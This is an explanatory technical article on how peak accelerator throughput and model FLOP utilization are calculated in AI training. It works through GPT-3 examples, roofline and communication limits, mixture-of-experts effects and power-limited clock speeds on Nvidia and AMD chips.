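# Peak throughput and achieved utilization in AI training

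## What peak throughput and model FLOP utilization measure

The arithmetic in training a large AI model is almost all matrix multiplication. Developers run it on accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers state a peak throughput for each chip, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, each an addition or a multiplication) it could perform per second if its matrix hardware worked on every clock cycle. Training runs fall far short of this peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) examined 608 training jobs that one research group ran on Nvidia H100 GPUs in August and September 2025. On average, the operations the models required came to 25.1% of what the chips could have performed at peak.

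Engineers call this percentage model FLOP utilization, or MFU. It also matters to anyone estimating how much training a dollar buys. These estimates tend to start from peak figures, which manufacturers publish, rather than utilization, which developers often don't disclose. Peak figures give the right trend only if utilization holds steady across chip generations and cluster sizes. If utilization falls as chips get faster, peak figures overstate the progress, and if it rises, they understate it. Finding out which has happened requires knowing what goes into the numerator and denominator of MFU, and this varies more among published percentages than it appears to.

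### Chips, number formats and the division of work

An Nvidia GPU contains many identical streaming multiprocessors, each with ordinary arithmetic units and Tensor Cores. A Tensor Core multiplies two small tiles of numbers and adds the result to a third tile in a single instruction. According to Pedersen and colleagues, one multiprocessor of an H100 can perform 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers in its Tensor Cores, compared with 256 on 32-bit numbers in its ordinary units. The peak quoted for AI training is the Tensor Core rate.

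Tensor Cores accept numbers in several formats. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 bits, and NVFP4, introduced with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in 4 bits. Halving the bits usually doubles the stated peak throughput, so a peak figure is hard to interpret without its format.

No single chip could train a large model in a useful time. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, would take about 288 years on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, usually by combining three methods. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the examples and pools its results with the other groups. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices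 inside each layer across several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of layers and passes the data from one chip to the next. All three methods require chips to exchange data, and pipeline parallelism also leaves some chips idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

### Peak throughput

The peak is a product of three design numbers:

Peak throughput = compute units × FLOPs per cycle per unit × clock frequency

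The H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, each performing 4,096 FLOPs per cycle in BF16, and its Tensor Cores run at up to 1,830 MHz. Multiplying these gives 989 trillion FLOPs per second (989 TFLOP/s), the figure in Nvidia's specification. In FP8 the figure doubles to 1,978 TFLOP/s.

The clock speed is the easiest of the three factors to get wrong. Other parts of the H100 run at up to 1,980 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Tensor Cores do not reach that speed in the formats used for training. Multiplying by 1,980 MHz would give a peak of about 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is some 8% too high, and every utilization figure computed from it would be too low. Nvidia has not published a separate Tensor Core clock for the GB200, a Blackwell product. Using the general maximum of 2,062 MHz, with 148 multiprocessors performing 8,192 FLOPs per cycle each, gives 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU in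 BF16, which again matches the specification.

From the H100 to the GB200, peak throughput grew by a factor of about 2.5. The number of multiprocessors rose by 12% and the clock speed by 13%. The remaining factor of two came from Tensor Cores that do twice as much work in each cycle. These chips need operands delivered twice as fast to stay busy, but the formula for peak throughput doesn't account for memory speed, the network between chips, or the power limit, which often holds the clock below its maximum under sustained load. Peak throughput is an upper limit calculated from the chip's design rather than measured on a running chip.

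Nvidia often prints a second, larger figure for peak throughput marked "with sparsity", which applies when half the entries of a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern that the hardware can skip. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, and published MFU is calculated from the dense peak, which is half the figure marked "with sparsity". *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026), for instance, divides a figure for a system of 72 GPUs by 72 and then by two, which gives the same 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU. A run at 40% of the dense peak would be at 20% of the sparse peak.

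### Model FLOP utilization

Google researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model. They began from tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If a cluster performed only the operations that the model requires, and performed them at peak throughput, it would process some maximum number of tokens per second. MFU is the number it does process, divided by that maximum. Rearranged, this becomes the form in common use:

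MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)

Three of the four quantities are easy to obtain. The training software logs tokens per second, the developer knows how many chips are running, and the manufacturer states the peak. FLOPs per token takes some derivation. The usual estimate, which Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, take over from the PaLM paper, is

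FLOPs per token ≈ 6N + 12LHQT

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of each head and T the length of the training sequences in tokens.

The 6 counts the FLOPs per parameter for each token, with 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. It takes twice as many FLOPs because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one: one for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs and one for the gradient with respect to its weights.

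The second term covers attention, the step in which a token draws on the other tokens in its sequence. These operations involve no parameters, so 6N doesn't include them. In each layer, comparing a token with T others takes 2HQT FLOPs, and forming a weighted sum over the same T tokens takes another 2HQT. The total for each of the L layers is 4HQT for the forward pass alone and 12HQT with the backward pass included. The formulas in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, show the same factor of three between inference and training, with coefficients of 2 and 4 for inference and 6 and 12 for training.

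How much attention adds depends on the sequence length, T. In a transformer of the standard shape, N is close to 12L(HQ)², so the ratio of the second term to the first is about T/(6HQ). GPT-3 has a width HQ of 12,288, and with sequences of 2,048 tokens attention adds under 3%, which people often leave out. For a model a third as wide, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, it adds a third, which is too much to ignore. The formula also counts every pair of tokens, although a language model in which each token attends only to earlier ones needs about half of them. On long sequences, two careful people can therefore calculate different percentages for the same run.

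For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should include only those active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists 501.3 billion parameters for its Beam model, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Using the total instead would inflate 6N, and with it most of the reported MFU, by a factor of 21. *CCL-Bench 1.0* also subtracts the input embeddings from N. These are the table that turns tokens into vectors, and looking up a row takes no multiplication. For a model the size of GPT-3, this changes the count by less than half a percent.

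MFU counts only matrix multiplications, which make up almost all of the arithmetic but can account for much less of the running time. In a December blog post, NVIDIA (2026) cites a study of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the FLOPs and 61% of the running time. A low MFU is therefore not enough to tell whether the chips were busy with other operations, exchanging data or idle. MFU also depends on the period measured. Hagemann and colleagues ran each configuration for ten training steps, discarded the first and averaged the other nine. This is reasonable for comparing configurations, but it excludes the time lost to crashes and restarts in a run that lasts for months, which engineers track separately as goodput. When a run mixes number formats, MFU also depends on which format's peak is used as the divisor. Hu reports 86.3% for a run with mostly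 4-bit matrix multiplications, measured against the BF16 peak.

### Hardware FLOP utilization and recomputation

Before the PaLM paper, most reports used a different fraction, now called hardware FLOP utilization (HFU). It has the same denominator, but its numerator includes every operation the chips execute, whether or not the model requires it.

The gap between the two comes mainly from activation recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. Developers can discard most of them and recompute them shortly before they are needed. This requires a second forward pass, so the chips execute 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 FLOPs per parameter and token instead of 2 + 4 = 6. The extra 2 FLOPs don't add to what the model learns.

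HFU rises with this repeated work, so a run can have a higher HFU without finishing sooner. According to NVIDIA, MFU was proposed as a replacement for this reason. A model requires the same operations per token on any chip and with any software, so for a given model and cluster, MFU rises only when tokens per second rise.

In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), Nvidia researchers trained a model with the dimensions of GPT-3 on 64 A100 GPUs, first with full recomputation and then with a method that repeats only part of the attention step, where discarding activations saves much memory and repeating the work takes little compute. The time for one training iteration fell from 18.13 to 13.75 seconds. With the new method, they measured an HFU of 52.8% and an MFU of 51.4%. The paper has no utilization figures for the slower version, but the two iteration times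 imply an MFU of about 39%, and adding the repeated forward pass brings the HFU to about 52%. The new method therefore raised both training speed and MFU by nearly a third, while HFU barely changed.

Recomputation can either lower or raise throughput. Narayanan and colleagues tested it on a model with 145 billion parameters, using 128 A100s. At small batch sizes, it lowered throughput by up to 33%. But it also freed memory for larger batches, which leave less of the pipeline idle, and at those sizes throughput was up to twice the best achieved without recomputation. MFU reflects both the loss and the gain because it is calculated from the number of tokens processed per second.

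### A worked example

Narayanan and colleagues reported a "percentage of theoretical peak" before the term MFU existed, so readers have to use these definitions to work out which fraction it is.

Their example is GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, on 1,024 A100 GPUs. Each GPU achieved 140 TFLOP/s, and the A100's BF16 peak is 312. The formula behind the 140 settles what it includes. They count the FLOPs of one forward pass through a layer, add twice as many for the backward pass and once as many again for recomputation, and so multiply the forward count by four. At two FLOPs per parameter on the forward pass, this makes eight per parameter and token. The 140 TFLOP/s is a hardware rate, and the percentage is HFU:

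HFU = 140 ÷ 312 = 45%

Only six of every eight operations were ones that the model required. The useful rate was therefore 105 TFLOP/s per GPU:

MFU = 105 ÷ 312 = 34%

The same numbers give the training time. Each token requires 8 × 175 billion = 1.4 trillion executed operations, so a GPU executing 140 trillion per second processes 100 tokens per second, and 1,024 GPUs process 102,400. At that speed, 300 billion tokens take 2.93 million seconds, or about 34 days. The paper gives the general rule as training time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters ÷ (GPUs × achieved FLOP/s per GPU). The rule omits attention and the output layer, which would add less than a day.

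The definition of MFU also gives 34% when we multiply 102,400 tokens per second by 6 × 175 billion FLOPs per token and divide by 1,024 × 312 trillion FLOPs per second. At full peak and without recomputation, the same training would have taken 11.4 days. The other 22 or so days went to recomputation and to everything that kept the Tensor Cores from running at full speed.

In the paper's best-known result, Narayanan and colleagues reported 163 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 52% of peak, for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. The same correction gives an MFU of about 39%. Part of any apparent decline from 52% to a recent run's MFU therefore comes from the change in definition.

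Conversions of this kind are accurate only to within a percentage point or two. Hagemann and colleagues converted three smaller runs from the same paper and got MFUs of 34.2%, 34.6% and 34.8%, whereas taking six-eighths gives 32.5%, 33.2% and 33.7%. The results differ because they estimated the time per step with the short rule, which omits attention, but included attention in the FLOPs per token, so they slightly overstated the useful work done in that time. Taking six-eighths is the safer conversion here.

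### The "GPU utilization" in monitoring tools

The "GPU utilization" percentage in common monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi is the share of recent time in which at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, was active. It has little to do with MFU because it does not depend on how many of the multiprocessors had work or whether the work was arithmetic.

A GPU can therefore show 100% utilization while its Tensor Cores do almost nothing. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) describes how utilization stays high and MFU drops when kernels spend their time moving data to and from memory. The same thing happens when chips communicate, because the transfers also run as kernels and the GPU counts as busy while it waits for other chips. In a Chinese-language blog post, *Day 1｜GPU 很忙？*, the engineer richhuang7420 (2026) gives the rule of thumb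 that, in training with heavy communication, the tool often shows nearly 100% while the multiprocessors are active 10–20% of the time. An operator who watched only the utilization figure could not tell the run in the worked example, at 34% MFU, from one running a third as fast.

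## Calculations of why a training run falls short of peak

At peak throughput, the GPT-3 run in the worked example would have taken 11.4 days instead of about 34. An engineer can estimate much of such a gap before a run starts, using only the chip's specification and the model's dimensions. Each calculation below accounts for only one cause, so it gives an upper limit on utilization.

### The roofline model

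A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and the roofline model compares the time for each. The arithmetic intensity of an operation is the number of FLOPs it performs divided by the number of bytes it moves to and from memory. Slides from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, ATPESC (2026), give the resulting limit as

Attainable FLOP/s = min(peak throughput, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

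The compute and memory limits are equal when arithmetic intensity equals peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth. For an H100, this is 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 FLOPs per byte. At a lower intensity, the Tensor Cores wait for data, so an operation with 100 FLOPs per byte can reach at most 34% of peak.

Multiplying the vectors of B tokens by a D × F matrix of weights takes 2BDF FLOPs. In BF16, reading both inputs and writing the result moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes, so

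Arithmetic intensity = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, simplifies this for the usual case in which B is much smaller than D and F. The intensity is then roughly B, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens in each matrix multiplication to stay busy. If all three dimensions are equal, each has to be about 890. Dividing a matrix multiplication among more chips shortens at least one of its dimensions, which lowers the intensity.

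The formula applies when the chip fetches the next data while it works on the current data. Without any overlap, the fetch time and compute time add up, which at worst doubles the total.

### How the balance changed across chip generations

The same comparison applies to the links between chips. The table gives link speeds per GPU in one direction, while manufacturers often list the sum of both directions. The "in-server link" is NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, which joins eight GPUs in a typical H100 server and 72 in a GB200 or Rubin rack. The network connects these servers or racks to one another.

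Most of the V100 and A100 figures are the eight-GPU server specifications in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), divided by eight. The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheet and SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The GB200 figures come from NVIDIA and from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, and those for Rubin, the newest generation, come from NVIDIA's current product page.

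| | V100 | A100 (40 GB) | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.9 | 1.55 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| In-server link (GB/s) | 150 | 300 | 450 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Network (GB/s) | 6.25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 225 |
| Peak FLOPs per byte of memory traffic | 139 | 201 | 295 | 313 | 208 |
| Peak FLOPs per byte of in-server traffic | 830 | 1,040 | 2,200 | 2,780 | 2,670 |
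| Peak FLOPs per byte of network traffic | 20,000 | 12,500 | 19,800 | 50,000 | 17,800 |

From the V100 to the H100, peak throughput grew by a factor of 7.9 and memory bandwidth by 3.7, so an operation needed about twice the arithmetic intensity to keep the chip busy. The ratio of throughput to memory bandwidth stayed roughly the same with the GB200. The ratio of throughput to NVLink bandwidth rose more, by a factor of 3.3 from the V100 to the GB200. The ratio of throughput to network bandwidth has no steady trend. It fell with the A100, then rose by a factor of 2.5 between the H100 and GB200 because network speed stayed at 50 GB/s. Rubin's faster network reversed that increase.

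The balance between compute and memory bandwidth can also change within a generation. The H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100, but its memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s, which lowers the arithmetic intensity needed to reach that peak to 206 FLOPs per byte.

Rubin looks well balanced partly because the table uses 16-bit peaks. Its BF16 peak is 1.6 times that of the GB200, but its FP8 peak is 3.5 times as high. A narrower format normally leaves the required number of tokens unchanged, since each number takes half the bytes and the peak doubles. On Rubin, however, the FP8 peak is more than four times the BF16 peak, so a matrix multiplication needs about 456 tokens in FP8 to keep the chip busy, compared with 208 in BF16. (Nvidia promised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth at Rubin's launch in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.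 That bandwidth would have lowered the FP8 requirement to about 398.) If memory bandwidth limits an operation on both chips, Rubin performs it 2.4 times as fast as a GB200 in either format, which is a larger gain than the BF16 peaks suggest but a smaller one than the FP8 peaks suggest.

### Operations other than matrix multiplication

A transformer also normalizes vectors, applies activation functions and adds the results of different layers. These operations perform few FLOPs but move a lot of data to and from memory. An operation that reads a BF16 number, performs one FLOP on it and writes the result moves four bytes, so its intensity is 0.25 FLOPs per byte. On an H100, its roofline limit is 0.84 TFLOP/s, less than 0.1% of peak.

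*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the consequences for one layer of BERT-large on V100s. This is the BERT study that Nvidia's blog post cites.

| Operations | Share of FLOPs | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalization | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element by element | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Even if every matrix multiplication had run at full peak, utilization could not have exceeded 61%. Speeding up only the Tensor Cores would lower this limit. If matrix multiplication sped up in proportion to the increase in peak throughput from the V100 to the H100, and everything else in proportion to the increase in memory bandwidth, matrix multiplication would take only 42% of the time.

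Software can recover part of the loss by fusing consecutive operations, so that intermediate results don't have to go out to memory and back. Ivanov and colleagues cut data movement by up to 22.91% by fusing operations and improving how data is laid out in memory. The layer then ran 1.30 times as fast as in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, and 1.08 times as fast as in DeepSpeed, which its developers had already tuned by hand.

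Large models also lose less than BERT did, so the BERT result is a poor guide to this loss in today's largest runs. For each token, the work in matrix multiplications grows with the square of the model's width, while the work in other operations grows roughly in proportion to the width. GPT-3 is 12 times as wide as BERT-large, so dividing the time of the other operations by 12 raises the limit from 61% to about 95% on a V100, and from 42% to about 90% on an H100.

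### Idle time in a pipeline

Suppose a pipeline has p stages, and developers divide each batch into m microbatches that they send through one after another. The last stage waits p − 1 steps for the first microbatch and then works for m steps, and the backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. Since all the stages have equal work, each is idle for the same share of the time:

Idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

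With p = 16 stages and m = 64 microbatches, the pipeline is idle for 15 ÷ 79, or 19%, of the total time. Narayanan and colleagues divide the idle time by the useful time instead, using (p − 1) ÷ m, which gives 23% for the same pipeline.

More microbatches shrink the idle share, but their number depends on the batch size. If the global batch and the size of each microbatch stay fixed, doubling the number of copies of the model halves the number of microbatches each copy receives. Going from 64 microbatches to 32 raises the idle share to 32%, and going to 16 raises it to 48%. Smaller microbatches would restore their number, but each matrix multiplication would then have fewer tokens and might fall below the chip's required intensity.

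Better schedules avoid much of this loss. Narayanan and colleagues give each chip v separate groups of layers instead of one contiguous block, so the pipeline fills and drains v times as fast and the m in the formula becomes vm. With four groups per chip, the idle share in the example drops from 19% to 5.5%, but traffic between stages grows fourfold.

Another schedule can remove all the idle time. During the backward pass, the preceding stage needs only the gradients of a layer's inputs, so a chip can postpone computing the weight gradients until it would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this requires at least 2p − 1 microbatches, or 31 in the example, and about twice as much memory as the schedule with several groups per chip.

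### When arithmetic can hide communication

In data parallelism, all copies of the model combine their gradients after each batch. For every parameter, each copy receives about two numbers, one while the copies add up their gradients and one while they distribute the result. In BF16 that makes four bytes. The backward pass performs four FLOPs per parameter for each token, so the number of backward FLOPs per byte exchanged equals the number of tokens that the copy processes. A copy can send the gradients of its last layers while it is still computing those of earlier ones. Ideally, the backward pass hides the whole exchange if

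Tokens per copy of the model > peak throughput per GPU ÷ network bandwidth per GPU

The right-hand side is the bottom row of the table of chips. On H100s, each copy of the model needs 19,800 tokens per batch, whatever the model's size. This holds whether the copy runs on 8 GPUs or 800, because spreading it over more GPUs divides both its arithmetic and its traffic among them.

This explains why a run with a fixed global batch eventually stops benefiting from more chips. A batch of 4.2 million tokens can supply 212 copies with the 19,800 tokens each needs to hide the exchange behind the backward pass. If each copy occupies one eight-GPU server, 1,024 H100s hold 128 copies, so the exchange stays hidden. With 2,048 GPUs, each copy has only 16,384 tokens, and the exchange outlasts the backward pass. The time chips then spend exchanging data without doing arithmetic is called exposed communication.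 It limits utilization to 88% even if arithmetic runs at full peak. With 4,096 GPUs the limit is 51%, so four times as many chips train the model only about twice as fast.

Strong scaling means adding chips while the total work stays fixed. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* describes proportional speedup as the goal of strong scaling, and says a model "cannot scale well" once communication takes longer than computation. In weak scaling, the batch grows with the number of chips, so each copy of the model processes the same number of tokens as before and can still overlap communication with computation.

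The GB200's larger NVLink domain makes up for its network ratio of 50,000, which would otherwise make it much worse for data parallelism than the H100. In *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of notes on the same online book, yashjayswal24 calculates that eight-GPU servers need 2,475 tokens per GPU with H100s and 5,625 with B200s, which have 2.25 times the peak and the same network. A 72-GPU rack can spread one copy of the model over nine times as many GPUs, so the GB200 needs 50,000 ÷ 72, or about 700 tokens per GPU.

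In tensor parallelism, the ratio of arithmetic to network traffic depends on the width of the weight matrices. A larger batch does not improve it, because chips exchange partial results for every token, so traffic grows as fast as the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that for H100 servers connected by an ordinary network, each server's piece of a weight matrix would have to measure about 26,400 numbers on a side to avoid a network bottleneck. GPT-3 is only 12,288 wide. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism among chips connected by NVLink and use pipeline or data parallelism between servers.

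### How large an efficient run can become

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints to estimate how large a training run could become before utilization falls. They assume that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter and finish within three months. Computation then grows with the square of the parameter count, and the number of GPUs must grow in proportion to it. The work in one layer for one batch grows more slowly, so each GPU gets smaller pieces, until memory and network traffic take longer than the arithmetic.

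How soon this happens depends on how the batch size and number of layers grow. The baseline starts with a batch of about 4 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOPs and increases it with the sixth root of total computation. The number of layers grows at a similar rate, a rate the researchers inferred from models in an earlier study. For each run size, a program searches for the fastest way to divide the work. It uses clock speeds that the chips can sustain under load and assumes that most communication overlaps with arithmetic, except for the gradient exchange and traffic while the pipeline fills and drains. It ignores chip failures, activation recomputation and the arithmetic of attention, and most of these omissions make its estimates optimistic.

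They place the threshold where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs on V100s, 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. It is lower on the H100 than on the A100 because memory and network speeds increased less than arithmetic speed between the two.

A run can exceed this threshold at the price of lower utilization, but latency sets a harder limit. Each matrix multiplication and the communication after it take some minimum time, however many GPUs share the work. The researchers put it at 9 microseconds, based partly on a floor of 4.5 microseconds that they measured for a multiplication on A100. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article from the research group where Erdil worked, derives the limit in a few steps. With N parameters,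 a batch of B tokens and 20N training tokens, the run needs 20N ÷ B updates, one after another. With two multiplications per layer in each direction, an update takes at least 4 × layers × latency. The updates fit into the training time only if

N ≤ training time × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

For three months of training, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, N is nearly 400 trillion parameters, and training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs. Using more GPUs does not help beyond that point.

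The threshold for efficient training is very sensitive to the assumptions, as variations on the H100 baseline show:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold for dense models (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies divided by ten | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed everywhere and latencies divided by ten | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch grows with the 0.47th power of training tokens | 3 × 10³⁰ |
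| Batch grows with the 0.33rd power of computation | 3 × 10³³ |

Both batch-size rules in the table come from published experiments, and they differ by a factor of a thousand. In the researchers' simplified formula, the threshold grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, which is why larger batches help so much. But beyond a critical batch size, each additional token in a batch improves the update less. A run could then keep its MFU high while each FLOP improves the model less.

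In 2024, the largest known run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and Epoch AI expected runs to grow four- to fivefold a year and reach the threshold in about three years, in late 2027. At that rate, the largest runs would now be near 10²⁷ FLOPs, roughly 20 times too small to test the prediction. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that new data centers and chip factories take longer to plan and build as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the data center campuses under discussion for 2030 would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs.

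Newer hardware raises the threshold. Entering GB200 specifications into the researchers' bandwidth formula, with a 72-GPU rack in place of an eight-GPU server, gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, ten times the H100 figure. For Rubin in BF16, the bandwidth threshold is higher than 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, the point at which latency alone would start to lower utilization. The forecast of a decline at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs therefore applies to H100 clusters with ordinary networks, which developers are unlikely to use for runs of that size.

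Today's training runs are far below the threshold, so these scaling limits cannot explain the average MFU of 25% that Pedersen and colleagues found across H100 jobs. The shortfall must come from losses that the idealized model leaves out or assumes developers will avoid.

### Why mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower MFU

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some large matrices with many smaller sets of matrices, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the chips must still store every expert and read the weights of each one that receives a token. The intensity of a matrix multiplication is roughly its number of tokens, so dividing tokens among experts lowers the intensity. If a GPU processes 4,096 tokens at a time and sends each to 4 of 64 experts, an expert receives 256 tokens on average, and an H100 can reach at most 87% of peak in these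 multiplications. With 256 experts, the average falls to 64 tokens and the limit to 22%.

Developers can restore the intensity with expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. Each chip then collects the tokens for its experts from many others. This eases the shortage of memory bandwidth but requires communication in every layer that has experts. For an expert with two matrices and an inner width of F, the forward and backward passes together perform about 1.5F FLOPs per byte received in BF16. With F at 2,048, that is about 3,100 FLOPs per byte. An H100 needs 2,200 FLOPs per byte to hide traffic over NVLink and 19,800 to hide it over the network. The experts' arithmetic can therefore hide the exchange within a server, but between servers the exchange takes over six times as long as the arithmetic. The 72-GPU racks also help by letting developers spread experts over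 dozens of chips without using the slower network.

The gradient exchange also becomes harder to hide, because it involves all the parameters while the arithmetic involves only the active ones. At the 21-to-1 ratio of total to active parameters in Reflection's Beam model, each copy on H100s would need about 420,000 tokens per batch instead of 19,800, so a batch of 4.2 million tokens could supply only about 10 copies instead of 212. Uneven routing lowers utilization further, because the other chips wait for those with popular experts.

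However, sparsity does not necessarily limit the size of an efficient run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations put the H100 threshold at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs for mixture-of-experts models, compared with 2 × 10²⁸ for dense ones. The two researchers assumed perfectly even routing and a batch size that grows with the square root of the number of experts. In their simplified formula, that growth exactly offsets the loss of intensity, but they had no experiments showing that batches can grow this way without wasting tokens.

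## Benchmarks of single chips and kernels

Part of the shortfall arises inside each chip, which runs well below its stated peak even when it only multiplies large matrices and never has to wait for a network. An H100 can sustain at most about 74% of its peak, because it has to lower its clock speed to stay within its power limit. Newer chips tend to fall further below their stated peaks than older ones, so peak figures overstate how much faster chips have become.

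### Padding matrices to fit the hardware

A GPU divides the result of a matrix multiplication into tiles of a fixed size, for example 256 × 160 numbers. If the matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the remainder with zeros, and the Tensor Cores multiply those as well. With tiles of this size, a matrix 4,096 numbers on a side needs 16 tiles in one direction and 26 in the other, which adds 1.6% to the work. For a matrix 384 on a side, padding adds 67%. These extra operations don't count toward the numerator of MFU, so padding lowers MFU.

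Pedersen and colleagues measured how many operations padding adds on an H100 and a GB200 by comparing the number the hardware executed with the number the multiplication required. They tested square matrices from 128 to 16,384 on a side in steps of 128, along with about 1,000 of random size. For matrices of at least 4,096 in the regular series, padding added 2–3% on average and 9% at most. For random sizes above 4,096, it added about 5% on average and 12% at most. Below 512 it could add more than 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

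Developers can therefore avoid most of this loss by choosing model dimensions that suit the tiles. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to fit to the tiles because the number of tokens each expert receives varies. If an expert receives 64 tokens and the tiles are 128 tokens tall, half of its arithmetic is wasted.

### Power limits and clock speed

Clock speed matters much more. Pedersen and colleagues ran a long BF16 multiplication of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices on an H100 and sampled its clock a thousand times a second. The clock ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, whereas the stated peak is based on 1,830 MHz. At the average clock, Tensor Cores busy on every cycle would deliver 731 TFLOP/s, or 74% of peak.

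The reason is power. A chip uses most of its power when transistors switch, and this part is roughly

Power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Activity is the share of transistors that switch in a cycle, and capacitance is a property of the chip that determines how much energy each switch takes. During a large matrix multiplication, nearly all the Tensor Cores work at once, so activity is high and the chip would exceed its power limit at the maximum clock. Its power management therefore lowers the clock, and usually the voltage with it, until power is back within the limit. The Tensor Cores still perform the same number of FLOPs per cycle, but there are fewer cycles per second.

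Activity also depends on the numbers being multiplied. In *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024), the engineer Horace He describes multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on an A100. Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS, reached 258 TFLOP/s, or 83% of peak. The profiling tool for CUTLASS, another Nvidia library, showed 288 TFLOP/s for a multiplication of the same size. CUTLASS appeared faster because its profiler had filled the matrices with more predictable numbers. With such numbers, fewer bits change from one operation to the next, so the chip can keep a higher clock within its 400 W limit.

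In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found that changing only the values in the matrices noticeably changed the power a multiplication used. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) report in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* that the MI300A multiplied matrices of zeros up to 44.5% faster than ordinary ones. A benchmark that uses convenient data, such as zeros, can therefore give a much higher figure than a training run could reach.

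Temperature has a smaller effect. Meta reported that throughput in its Llama 3 405B training run varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds (quoted in Willison, 2024).

A lower clock also relaxes the other limits on utilization. At 731 TFLOP/s, an H100 needs 218 rather than 295 FLOPs per byte of memory traffic to stay busy, and each copy of a model needs about 14,600 rather than 19,800 tokens per batch to hide its gradient exchange. Chips that spend time waiting use less power, so they may be able to run at a higher clock when they are working. Multiplying the 74% by limits calculated at full clock speed would therefore count some of the loss twice.

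### How close different chips come to their peaks

The table compares dense peaks with the best sustained or benchmarked rates for matrix multiplication. The H100 figure is the limit set by its measured clock, so its actual throughput would be somewhat lower. The GB200 figure comes from hardware counters, which showed about 55% utilization while Pedersen and colleagues ran 16-bit multiplications for 50 minutes.

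| Chip | Format | Stated peak (TFLOP/s) | Measured (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 258 | 83% |
| Nvidia H100 | BF16 | 989 | at most 731 | at most 74% |
| Nvidia GB200 | FP16 | 2,500 | about 1,375 | about 55% |
| AMD MI250X | FP16 | 383 | 273 | 71% |
| AMD MI250X | BF16 | 383 | 287 | 75% |
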